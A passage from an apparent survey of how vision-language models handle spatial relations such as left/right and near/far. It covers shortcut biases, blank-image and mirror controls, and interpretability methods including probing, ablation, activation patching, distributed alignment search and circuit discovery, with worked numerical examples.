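The simplest shortcut is to prefer one answer. On CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers "left" to 71.0% of the left/right questions, although "left" is correct for only 47.8%. Because "left" is always option A in this benchmark, a preference for the word can't be distinguished from a preference for the letter. Cui, Yang and colleagues also note that the low numerical precision of their main runs contributed to the bias. It sometimes gave the two options exactly equal scores, and the software then chose the first.

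Less obviously, the object names alone can suggest the preposition, because a mug is usually on a table and a house is usually above the water. Wen and colleagues write that earlier researchers predicted many relations in photographs from the object categories, without using the images. Wen and colleagues' transformer was the first vision system to convincingly beat a baseline that received only the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects. Those coordinates are enough to determine "left of", but they allow only a good guess at "in" or "on".

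A third shortcut, which does use the image, is to assume that the object higher in the picture is farther away. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions of CV-Bench by whether this rule gives the right answer. The rule was right for 363 questions and wrong for 65, and in another 172 the two objects were at nearly the same height. So a model that used only this rule would be right on 85% of the questions where the heights clearly differ.

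Models rely on this rule. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 98.1% on the CV-Bench questions that fit it and 90.8% on those that contradict it. On a second benchmark, EmbSpatial-Bench, the scores were 73.3% and 41.7%. More training can raise the overall score while strengthening the shortcut. After Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two million spatial examples, its EmbSpatial-Bench accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% on questions that fit the rule and fell from 32.6% to 24.0% on those that contradict it. Because the first group is more than seven times as large as the second, combined accuracy rose from about 52% to 57%.

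Photographs contain other depth cues, such as size and overlap, so Min and colleagues rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Sliding an object around the tunnel wall changes its height in the picture without changing its depth. The original Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower.

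### The blank-image study

Liao and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image of the same size, leaving the question unchanged, and comparing the scores. Their questions come from ViewSpatial-Bench and ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on questions with each of the two possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. In the "wrong photograph" column, the model was given a photograph from another question.

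| Relation | Questions | Real image | Grey image | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 518 | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above/below | 376 | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front/back | 153 | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model depends on the image for left and right and mostly uses it correctly, but the image makes no difference for above and below. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a default towards "above", because the model recognises about 99% of the "above" cases and only 40% of the "below" cases. A fixed default can't fully explain the results, since it would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model reaches 70% without an image. Presumably the model also uses the object names.

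For front and back, the model does worse with the image than without it, so it must be extracting some information about depth and applying it backwards. Its accuracy stayed below chance when the questions used "closer" and "farther" instead of "front" and "back".

The same broad pattern appeared across 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, though less uniformly than the paper's summary suggests. Eleven models scored between 66% and 88% on left/right. SmolVLM-2.2B, Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen-3B were at chance, but the summary mentions only SmolVLM-2.2B. On front/back, scores ranged from 22% to 53%. With 153 questions, a score in the mid-forties could come from guessing, but six models scored below 40%. On above/below, Liao and colleagues conclude that all the capable models rely mainly on priors, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 94.6%. If they are right, the wording of those questions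 almost gives the answers away, so the questions are as much at fault as the models.

The result is different on other images. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% at telling "on" from "under" but 47.6% when it was shown the wrong photograph, so it does use the image for a vertical relation there. It also scored 99.5% at telling "in front of" from "behind", but 50% with a grey image. The blank-image test therefore needs repeating for each new combination of model, relation and question set.

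The control also matters for edits inside the network. When Liao and colleagues amplified the internal signal for above and below, the model's plain accuracy on these questions rose from 59% to 79%. The same edit raised accuracy nearly as much, by 19 points, when the model was given a grey image, so it had strengthened a guess rather than brought out hidden visual knowledge.

### Five controls on one item

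Suppose a photograph shows a fork to the left of a plate, with both objects in the left half of the picture. Asked "Where is the fork relative to the plate?", with the options A (left) and B (right), the model answers "left". Five controls help narrow down why it gives that answer.

1. Replace the photograph with a grey image and ask again.
2. Mirror the photograph. The correct answer becomes "right".
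3. Swap subject and reference: "Where is the plate relative to the fork?" The correct answer is again "right".
4. Swap the options, so that A means right and B means left. The correct answer is still "left", now under B.
5. Keep the item for further study only if the model was correct on both the original and the mirrored photograph.

The table gives the answers that different ways of solving the item would produce in the first four controls.

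| How the model answers | Original | Grey | Mirrored | Objects swapped | Options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two positions | left | either | right | right | left |
| Compares them with the sign reversed | right | either | left | left | right |
| Always says "left" | left | left | left | left | left |
| Always picks option A | left | left | left | left | right |
| Assumes that forks lie left of plates | left | left | left | right | left |
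| Reports which half of the picture the subject is in | left | either | right | left | left |

No single control is enough. A model that relies on how tables are usually set passes both swaps and fails only on the mirrored photograph. A model that reports the subject's half of the picture passes the mirror test but fails when the objects trade roles. A model that locates both objects but always reports the fork's side, whichever object the question asks about, would give the same answers. To distinguish these last two models, the experimenter can move the fork and plate together into the right half of the picture. The model that reports the subject's half then outputs "right" for the fork, while the other still outputs "left".

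The grey image is weak evidence on a single item, because a model that normally compares positions still has to answer when there is nothing to see, and it may answer "left". Testing many items is more informative because the experimenter can then compare the two accuracies, as Liao and colleagues did.

The last control discards more questions than accuracy alone would suggest. Cui, Yang and colleagues kept 344 of the 383 left/right questions in CV-Bench for Qwen3-VL-4B but only 186 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had answered 73% of the originals correctly. No questions pass if the model always gives the same answer, and a quarter pass if it guesses at random. Also requiring correct answers after both swaps would reduce the share that pass by guessing to one in 16.

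This filter also biases the sample toward items that the model handles well, so a mechanism found on them explains the model's successes and may not explain its errors. The filter would also discard every item from a model that compares positions with the sign reversed, even though such a model locates both objects and uses the image each time. The experimenter should therefore look at the full pattern of answers before discarding any items.

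## Testing whether a supposed step exists

A model that passes every control on the fork and the plate must depend on where both objects are, but we can't tell from its answers whether a separate step compares the two positions. To find out, researchers either observe the network's weights and internal vectors or change them and see what happens to the answer. Observation can suggest where a step is, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on it, and interventions also produce false positives.

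### Reading the weights

The most direct method is to look at the learned weights and work out what they compute. Chris Olah and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that names the objects in photographs. One unit in its middle layers responds to cars and takes input from units in the previous layer that respond to car windows and wheels. Windows excite the car unit in the upper part of its filter and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels do the reverse.

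Suppose the weights are +2 for windows at the top, −1 for windows at the bottom, −1 for wheels at the top and +2 for wheels at the bottom. The unit's total is then 2 + 2 = 4 when the windows are above the wheels, and −1 − 1 = −2 when the wheels are above the windows. The unit detects a spatial relation because the network stores "windows above wheels" as a spatial template, without representing the height of either part as a number or comparing the two heights. The same weights can't be used to decide whether a cup is above a plate, so this is a dedicated mechanism, an alternative to visual routines.

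Weights show what a unit will compute from its inputs on any image, including untested ones. The labels researchers give units are less reliable. They call something a "window unit" because windows excite it in the images they looked at, but it may respond to other things too. Weights are also less informative in a transformer, where the image determines which patches exchange information.

### Attention patterns

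For a transformer, researchers can record which patches each attention head draws on. Lepori and colleagues used these records to score each head from 0 to 1. For each of the two objects in an image, they computed the share of the head's attention that goes from the object's patches to patches outside it. They took the larger of the two shares and averaged it over 1,000 images. If 20% of the attention from a cup's patches goes outside the cup, and 60% of the attention from a plate's patches goes outside the plate, the head scores 0.6 for that image. Heads with low scores are local, meaning that they attend mostly within objects, and those with high scores are global.

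A global head could carry information from the plate to the cup, so the pattern shows where a comparison could take place. It doesn't show what the head transfers, which might be the plate's colour rather than its position, or whether later layers use it. A head can also score high without attending to the second object, because background patches count as "outside" too. The score includes them because these models often move information about objects into the background. Lepori and colleagues therefore also measured attention to the other object and to the background separately.

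### Probes and similarity

To find out whether internal vectors contain the relation, an experimenter trains a probe on vectors from some images, labelled "left" or "right", and tests it on vectors from other images. If the probe succeeds, a simple readout can extract the relation from the vectors, but the network itself may have no such readout.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found this gap in encoders that score how well a caption fits an image. Probes read the left/right relation from the image vector with scores between 0.65 and 0.94, depending on the encoder, where 0.5 is chance. But every encoder performed at chance when its own scores were used to pick whether a photograph or its mirror image better fit a given caption.

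The choice of label also matters. Probes in the same study could tell a photograph from its mirror image with a score of 0.99 or better. That task is easier because any asymmetry in the picture could give the answer, such as which side a cup's handle is on. A probe trained on it would therefore provide little evidence about the relation between two objects. A flexible readout can also fit chance patterns in the training data. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) guards against this by repeating its readout of object locations with shuffled labels.

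Information can also stay readable in the residual stream after the network has stopped using it. Lepori and colleagues trained probes to read an intermediate "same" or "different" judgement, and the probes were nearly perfect from about layer 5 to the end of the network. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream reversed the judgement reliably at layer 5 but not at deeper layers.

Representational similarity analysis needs no trained readout. The experimenter measures how similar the internal vectors are for every pair of images, then correlates these similarities with the ones a hypothesis predicts. Suppose four images each show one shape, either red or blue, on the left or the right.

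| Pair of images | Measured similarity | Predicted if the vector codes position | Predicted if it codes colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Red right, blue right | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Red left, red right | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue left, blue right | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red left, blue right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red right, blue left | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The measured column correlates at 0.97 with the position hypothesis and at −0.29 with the colour hypothesis, so the vectors are organised mainly by position. This is only a correlation, and it can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same similarities. For example, if captions always mention the left object first, "position" and "order of mention" will fit the data equally well.

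### Ablation

Ablation means removing part of the network and measuring how much performance drops. If accuracy on "left of" falls, the model needed that part, at least in its normal state. But the model can need a part for something other than computing the relation.

Setting a component to zero can lower a model's accuracy even if the component carries no information about the fork's position. Suppose the later layers add the component's output to a number from the rest of the network, subtract 4, and answer "left" if the result is positive and "right" otherwise. The component outputs 4 for every image. The rest of the network outputs +2 when the fork is on the left and −2 when it is on the right, so the results are +2 and −2 and both answers are correct. Setting the component to zero changes the results to −2 and −6, so the model always answers "right" and its accuracy drops to 50%. Replacing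 the component's output with its average over many images, which is also 4, would have left the answers unchanged.

Real models collapse in a similar way. When Cui, Yang and colleagues gave all patches in the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B the same column number, the model's accuracy on left/right questions fell to about 50%, and 99.2% of its answers were "left". Accuracy alone would not distinguish this from random guessing, so experimenters should also look at the answers.

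Researchers also need to know that the damage is specific. One control is to test the model on a task that shouldn't suffer. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the column information from three models, accuracy on above/below questions changed by at most 5.6 percentage points. Another control is to remove something else of the same size. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing out heads that gather information from an object's region of the image, and then the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Zeroing the heads that gather object information made the model significantly worse at predicting the next word.

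Ablation can also miss a component that matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that language models contain backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when another component fails. When this happens, ablating the component that usually produces the answer doesn't change the answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids some of the problems with replacing a vector with zeros, because the replacement is a vector the network produces. The experimenter runs the model on a photograph and on its mirror image, stores the vectors, then repeats one run with a single vector taken from the other.

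The usual measure is the difference between two logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let d be the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right". The share of the mirror-induced change that the patched vector explains is

share = (d(patched) − d(receiving run)) / (d(source run) − d(receiving run)).

Suppose d is +3 for the photograph and −2 for its mirror image. The experimenter puts one vector from the photograph's run into the mirrored run, and d rises to +1. This vector therefore accounts for (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 60% of the difference in d between the two runs.

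The same ratio appears under several names. Song and colleagues call it a restore score. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides an "indirect effect" by a "total effect". In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference.

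The ratio becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ. As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours in the image instead of mirroring it, and the ratio then ranged from about −20 to 20. Dividing by a very small difference can produce such extreme values. For example, if the log probability of "left" is −0.20 for the original image and −0.21 for the recoloured one, a patch that moves it to −0.30 has a ratio of 10. Song and colleagues therefore keep a pair of inputs only if each run favours its own correct answer and the two logit differences are at least 0.25 apart. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps only photographs that the model answers correctly both before and after flipping.

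Two experiments with the same average share can also differ in how many answers change. Suppose d is −2 in the receiving runs and +2 in the source runs, and the average share over ten questions is 0.4. If every question has a share of 0.4, d rises to −0.4 and no answer changes. If four questions have a share of 1 and six have a share of 0, four answers change. Song and colleagues and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) both report the proportion of changed answers as well as the size of the shift.

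A large share means that the vector carries something that differs between the two images and affects the answer. That could be the fork's position, the finished answer, or any other detail that mirroring reversed. Replacing the final vector at the last word always gives a share of 100%, because the model computes its answer from that vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the same for replacing the vectors of all tokens in a layer, provided the two inputs line up token by token. Patches are more informative when they are narrow, come early in the network, and change only one quantity.

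### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching works in two directions. In noising, the experimenter inserts a vector from a corrupted run into a normal one. This tests whether the original vector was necessary for the answer. In denoising, the experimenter inserts a vector from the normal run into a corrupted one. This tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, given that the rest of the network is still processing the corrupted input.

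The two tests can disagree, and the disagreement is useful. Suppose the corrupted image is so noisy that no head carries usable information about the fork or the plate.

| How the model works | Noising head 1 | Denoising head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only head 1 carries the order of the objects | Answer lost | Answer restored |
| Heads 1 and 2 both carry the order, and either is enough | Answer survives | Answer restored |
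| Head 1 carries the fork's position and head 2 the plate's | Answer lost | Answer not restored |

A model that compares two separately stored positions belongs in the last row. An experimenter who denoised only one head at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither head matters.

With a mirrored photograph in place of a noisy one, both runs have a definite answer, so either can count as the normal run. Inserting a vector from the mirrored run into the original run is noising if the original run counts as normal, and denoising if the mirrored run does. The middle row of the table also changes, because the two heads now conflict and the result depends on which has more influence.

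Sufficiency is usually a matter of degree. Cui, Yang and colleagues measure it as the percentage of questions on which an edit alone makes the model give the same answer as it does when the image is actually flipped.

### Patching single heads

If the model first selects a location and then retrieves what is there, different heads may carry out the two steps. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) describes two patching experiments designed to separate these steps using causal mediation analysis. The image shows two objects, for example a red square and a blue circle. The prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a", so the correct next word is "blue". The experimenters replace one head's output, only at the last word of the prompt, with its output for a second image.

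| Second image | Effect of patching a head that carries the place | Effect of patching a head that carries the colour |
|---|---|---|
| The square and the circle trade places | Later heads look where the square is, and "red" becomes more likely | None, because the missing object is still blue |
| A green triangle replaces the blue circle | None, because the place is the same | "Green" becomes more likely |

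The mediation score measures how far the patch moves the model towards the expected answer:

s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a]).

Here M(c)[a] is the logit of the original answer a in the normal run c, a\* is the answer the experimenter expects after the patch, and c\* is the patched run. Suppose the objects trade places, so that a is "blue" and a\* is "red". The logits for "blue" and "red" are 9 and 4 in the normal run, and 8 and 7 after the patch. The score is (7 − 8) − (4 − 9) = −1 + 5 = 4, which is positive even though the model would still answer "blue".

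A head that scores high in one experiment and near zero in the other has a specific role. The definition of a step requires this kind of evidence. Assouel and colleagues found a separate group of heads for each role.

The score has two weaknesses. First, it only detects a step that is concentrated in a few heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a handful of heads in the language model account for most of the effect when models locate objects. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found only a weak and diffuse signal when it patched the vision encoder's heads one by one on directional relations. The encoder may still be important, since many heads could each contribute a little. Second, a head that merely favours one word can score well if that word is the correct answer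 more often than the others. To prevent this, *Projective Steering* made each answer correct equally often.

The other weakness is that the score can be the same whether the patch redirects the model or only damages its answer. If the patch lowers "blue" from 9 to 5 and leaves "red" at 4, the score is (4 − 5) − (4 − 9) = 4, the same as before. But this time the patch has only weakened the right answer, without pointing the model to the red square.

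### Redirecting an answer or disrupting it

The problem is worse with two answer options, because an edit that stops a model from outputting "left" forces it to output "right", even if the edit merely scrambled the image. Cui, Yang and colleagues had this problem when they mirrored the column numbers of the patches inside the encoder without changing any pixels.

More answer options make it easier to tell whether an edit reverses direction or only disrupts the model. The photographs in What'sUp have four options: left, right, on and under. If an edit only disrupts the model and the new answer falls at random on one of the other three options, about a third of the changed answers should be the opposite direction. If the edit reverses direction, most of them should be. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the column numbers in models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL series, 72–91% of the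 changed answers went to the opposite side, compared with 3–39% when they shuffled the columns at random.

Edits that are not mirror images provide a second check. The table shows a four-column grid with the fork in column 1 and the plate in column 3.

| Edit to the column numbers | Fork | Plate | Order of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | Fork on the left |
| Mirror | 4 | 2 | Reversed |
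| Shift by half the grid | 3 | 1 | Reversed |
| Shuffle A | 2 | 3 | Kept |
| Shuffle B | 3 | 2 | Reversed |

A model that relies on the order of the objects should change its answer under shuffle B, which reverses that order, and keep it under shuffle A, which doesn't. If only the disruption matters, both shuffles should change the answer about equally often. On CV-Bench, the share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher, depending on the model, for random shuffles that reversed the order than for those that kept it. But shuffles that kept the order still changed 17–44% of the answers, so both order and disruption affect the models' answers.

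Even this check doesn't prove that the model compares two positions. Shifting the columns by half the grid moves two objects in the same half to the other half without changing their order. In InternVL3-2B, this shift changed 97% of the answers. A model that ignores the plate and reports which half of the picture the fork is in would behave the same way.

When the edit adds a vector, the matching control is a random vector of the same length. Kang and colleagues reversed about 64% of answers (the median over 11 models) by adding vectors that represent locations. Random vectors reversed 29.5%, so almost half of the effect could have come from just disturbing the model.

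### Learned subspaces

A head's output or a residual-stream vector usually encodes several properties at once. To change an object's colour without changing its shape, an experimenter has to replace only part of the vector. That part is more often a subspace, meaning one or more directions, each combining multiple coordinates, than a set of individual coordinates.

Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such a subspace by training. Lepori and colleagues applied it to the same-different task in roughly these steps.

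1. Write the hypothesis about the task (extract, compare, answer) as a small program.
2. Choose a base image, such as a red square and a blue square, and a source image that contains a red object.
3. Use the program to predict the effect of an edit. Changing the blue square's colour to red should change the answer from "different" to "same".
4. Rotate the vectors for the blue square and the red object, and exchange some of the rotated coordinates.
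5. Adjust the rotation and the choice of coordinates, over many pairs of images, until the model gives the predicted answers.
6. Test the result on new images.

If the training succeeds, swapping the content of the subspace it finds changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. But the training selects any subspace that has this effect, and Makelov and colleagues argue that it can find directions the model itself doesn't use.

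To illustrate Makelov and colleagues' argument, suppose part of a network produces two numbers, (4, 0) when the fork is on the left and (−4, 0) when it is on the right. The first number differs between the images, but nothing later in the network uses it, so they call its direction disconnected. Later layers do use the second number, and a higher value favours "left", but it is always 0, so they call its direction dormant. Replacing both numbers in (−4, 0) with those in (4, 0) therefore does not change the answer.

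Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula is

patched vector = b + (v·a − v·b) v,

where a is the vector from the source run, b is the vector in the receiving run, and v·a is the length of a's projection on v. With a = (4, 0) and b = (−4, 0), the projections are about 2.83 and −2.83, and the result is (−4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4). The second number is now 4, a value it never has in normal operation, and the answer moves towards "left". The patch appears to have found where the network stores the fork's side, but it has opened a path that was inactive.

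Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect the problem to be common in the hidden activations of MLPs, where many directions have no influence on the layer's output. They also report a success in the same task, a direction whose role they confirmed by other means, and they consider the residual stream a safer place to search.

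Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that everyone would accept as good. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

The main question is what it means for a network to use a direction. The same two-number example can also be described as a network with two active directions whose effects cancel. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second number by 4, and patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they find this one implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a cancelling pair.

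Tanyel and Ayvaz made the issue measurable in November 2026 by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, the parts' effects are 4 and −4, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect. In published results on language models, patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole vector. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as replacing the entire vector.

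Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the desired answer. When they instead trained the direction to match the change that the new input produces, most of the excess disappeared, both at the final vector (in tests on fourteen models) and inside the networks. They conclude that a larger effect is not by itself better evidence, and they compare effects with that of patching the whole vector at the same place.

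This gives experimenters a simple test, though it doesn't settle the dispute over dormant paths. If replacing the whole vector doesn't change the answer but replacing a learned part of it does, they need more evidence about that part before treating it as a step in the computation. Lepori and colleagues searched in the residual stream, which is safer. Another precaution is to choose the direction without looking at its effect, as Assouel and colleagues did by using the average difference between the vectors at two places in the image.

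### Circuits made of edges

The methods so far test one component or vector at a time. Circuit discovery is a search for the whole path, described as a set of connections, or edges, between components. For example, the fork's position might reach the answer through only one of the many heads that receive it.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, brought edge-level circuits to vision transformers. Each attention head and each MLP is a node in their graph, and an edge links a node to each later node that uses its output from the residual stream. Their method, Vi-CD, compares a photograph of, say, a zebra with a copy in which software has removed the animal and filled in the background. It tests the edges one by one, replacing the signal each carries with the signal from the zebra-free copy. If the zebra score doesn't change much, Vi-CD removes the edge from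 the circuit.

Suppose three earlier components contribute 3, 1 and 0.2 to a node when the zebra is present, and 0, 0.5 and 0.1 when it is absent. The full input is 4.2. If only the first edge is in the circuit, the node receives 3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6, which may be close enough to preserve the result.

A circuit is faithful if the network still does the task when only the circuit's edges carry the original signal. On a standard ViT-B classifier, the circuits found by Vi-CD contained fewer than 10% of the edges and still recognised the target class almost perfectly. The strongest earlier method, a gradient-based approximation called EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to reduce an error in CLIP models, which often misclassify an object when a misleading word appears on the image. Suppressing the circuit for this error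 reduced the error rate from 39.1% to 2.8% for large printed words, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. Repeated runs for the same class gave circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits. Their main accuracy test uses only images of the target class, so it doesn't measure how well a zebra circuit rejects images of horses.

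Reproducing the output doesn't guarantee that the internal connections are right either. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests this separately, using circuits whose nodes are learned features such as edges, curves or animal foreheads. It defines faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m is the score of the correct class. If the full network scores 8, an empty circuit 2 and the circuit 7, faithfulness is 5/6, or 83%. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to what is left after removing the circuit, so a low value is good. A third switches off features in one layer and measures how much the circuit's later features weaken. Averaged over circuit sizes, the best circuits scored 82–94% on faithfulness but only about 54% on the third measure, compared with 31–36% for random features.

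Neither study looked for a spatial relation. Vi-CD's circuits cover object classes, misleading text and the retrieval of images that show weapons. Applying the method to "left of" would require different image pairs, in which the counterfactual keeps both objects but swaps their positions, because removing the fork leaves no relation to test. The graphs would also need more detail. Vi-CD has one node per head for the entire image, and the feature-based method averages each feature over all patches, so an edge in either graph can show that two components communicate, but not whether information moved from the fork's patches to the plate's.

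## Finding stages in models trained on one relational task

To trace how information moves between the tokens for two objects, such as a fork and a plate, an experimenter has to know which tokens represent each object and what the network needs to compute. Small, purpose-built tasks make both clear. Researchers have trained networks on a single relational task and then examined their internal computations. The tasks studied include judging whether two objects are the same, telling left from right, and drawing two objects in a stated arrangement. However, a network trained for one task may solve it in a way that a general-purpose model would not.

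### From objects to pairs

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on two same-different tasks. In the discrimination task, each image shows two small coloured shapes on a white background, and the answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. With 16 shapes and 16 colours, there are 256 possible objects. Each object lies within exactly four patches. Its colour contains random noise, so the network can't succeed by comparing single pixels.

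The relational match-to-sample task is harder. The image shows two pairs of objects, with one pair always in the top left corner. The network has to judge each pair as same or different, then report whether the two judgements agree.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two red squares | Two blue circles | Same, because both pairs match |
| Two red squares | A blue circle and a green star | Different |
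| A red square and a blue circle | A green star and a yellow cross | Same, because neither pair matches |

Many animals can do discrimination but struggle with this task, as do children under six. The task is useful when looking for steps because the final judgement uses the two earlier judgements as input.

The main network was a 12-layer ViT from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. On new images it scored 99.3% on discrimination and 98.3% on matching. Its attention changed with depth in the order the tasks require. Attention within objects peaked at layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in matching. In matching, attention between the pairs peaked after that. After layer 6, the object patches attended almost entirely to the background, which the network may use as storage. Lepori and colleagues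 call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage.

The researchers also edited the object tokens. Using distributed alignment search, they found separate subspaces for shape and colour in the early layers. Replacing one object's colour changed the answer as predicted and left its shape unchanged. From layer 5 onwards, the same edits produced the predicted answer no more often than chance, so by then the answer no longer depended on these representations.

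While training the edit, the experimenters shuffled the four patches of the source object, so that colour from its top right patch might go into the other object's bottom left patch. This made the test for object representations strict, because the edit can only work if each patch carries information about the whole object. Taking the colour from the wrong object in the source image did not flip the answers, as expected.

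They then tested whether the comparison also works for vectors that stand for no real colour, as it should if the relational stage only checks whether two vectors are equal. They took images of two objects that differed only in colour and put the same new vector into the colour subspace of both, which should change the answer to "same". Sums of two real colour vectors worked best, and averages worked fairly well. Vectors with each coordinate sampled from its normal range had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. The network's comparison therefore extends beyond memorised colours, but only to vectors near those it normally encounters.

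The matching task allows a further test, because the network should judge each pair "same" or "different" before it compares the pairs. Adding the direction for the opposite judgement at layer 5 reversed a pair's judgement, whatever the shapes and colours of the objects. As a control, adding the direction for the judgement that a pair already had made little difference. Attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5. The judgement is therefore an editable intermediate result of the kind that the theory of visual routines predicts.

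In larger models, stages can run in parallel rather than in a single pipeline. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examines vision-language models that can match images either by the objects in them or by the relation between those objects. Both computations run at once and compete, and the direct answer reflects whichever dominates. Models that answer by relation still match by surface features, but the relational computation overwrites that result in the middle layers. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, never forms a relational circuit.

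### Breaking the symmetry between left and right

Telling left from right, unlike telling same from different, requires a network to treat the two sides differently. CLIP-style models are known to be poor at this. In *What's left can't be right*, Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque taught such a model the relation with synthetic data, and the improvement carried over to natural photographs, but their result leaves open what the model learns.

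Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, reduced the problem to a row of ten pixels. Each object is one pixel with a category number, and a typical caption is "17 is on the left of 19". They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that each image's vector would resemble its own caption's vector and no other caption's. In a typical run, the encoders saw 20 categories on their own but only the first 15 in pairs. The test used pairs from the remaining five, which the encoders could not have memorised.

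Accuracy on these new pairs rose with the number of categories in training, while the number of different arrangements per pair had little effect. This is plausibly because memorising pairs becomes impractical as the number of categories grows, so a rule that ignores identity works better.

To find the rule, Yamamoto and colleagues cut the image encoder down to a single attention layer with four heads and no MLP. Its output comes from the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any pixel and gathers information from the other tokens. In one head, the class token attended mostly to the object on the right, whichever object it was, while in the other three it attended more to the object on the left.

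The preference comes from the way a head scores pixels. Each token is the sum of a content vector E and a position vector P. If W combines the head's query and key weights, the main part of the match score has four terms:

score = E W Eᵀ + E W Pᵀ + P W Eᵀ + P W Pᵀ.

The vector to the left of W belongs to the class token and the one to the right to the pixel. The second term, the content–position term, rose steadily from left to right in the head that favoured the right and fell in the heads that favoured the left. It had no such slope in a model that was trained on few categories and failed on new pairs.

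The slope has to be steep enough to outweigh any preference for particular objects. Suppose object X is on the left and Y on the right. Let T be the head's preference for X over Y because of what they are, and Π its preference for the left position over the right one. X's lead over Y is then T + Π. If the objects trade places, Y is on the left and its lead over X is −T + Π. The head picks the same side both times only if these two numbers have the same sign, so their product must be positive:

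(Π + T)(Π − T) = Π² − T² > 0, which means |Π| > |T|.

For example, suppose a head's score is 1 higher for object 19 than for object 17 at the same position, and rises by 0.5 with each pixel to the right. With object 17 at pixel 3 and object 19 at pixel 7, object 19 scores higher by 1 + 2 = 3. After a swap, object 17 scores higher by 2 − 1 = 1, so the object on the right has the higher score both times. If the objects are in neighbouring pixels, position contributes only 0.5, and object 19 scores higher in both arrangements.

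A head that favours the right mostly copies the right-hand object's identity into the class token, and a head that favours the left copies the left-hand object's. Because the heads have different output weights, "17 then 19" and "19 then 17" give different results. Encoders with a single head stayed at or below about 50% accuracy on new pairs. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed heads from a working model and trained it further, all the two-head versions that reached high accuracy had kept one head of each type.

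This encoder compares positions inside attention, where weight is divided according to two scores that include position. No component subtracts one position from another, so a search for a stored difference between them would find nothing, even though the network computes the relation.

Removing terms from the scores confirmed the role of the slope. Besides the content–position and position–position terms, the scores include a smaller term that combines the pixel's position with a constant in the query. The table shows accuracy on new pairs for models with 20 categories.

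| Captions in training | Intact | Without content–position | Without position–position | Without all three |
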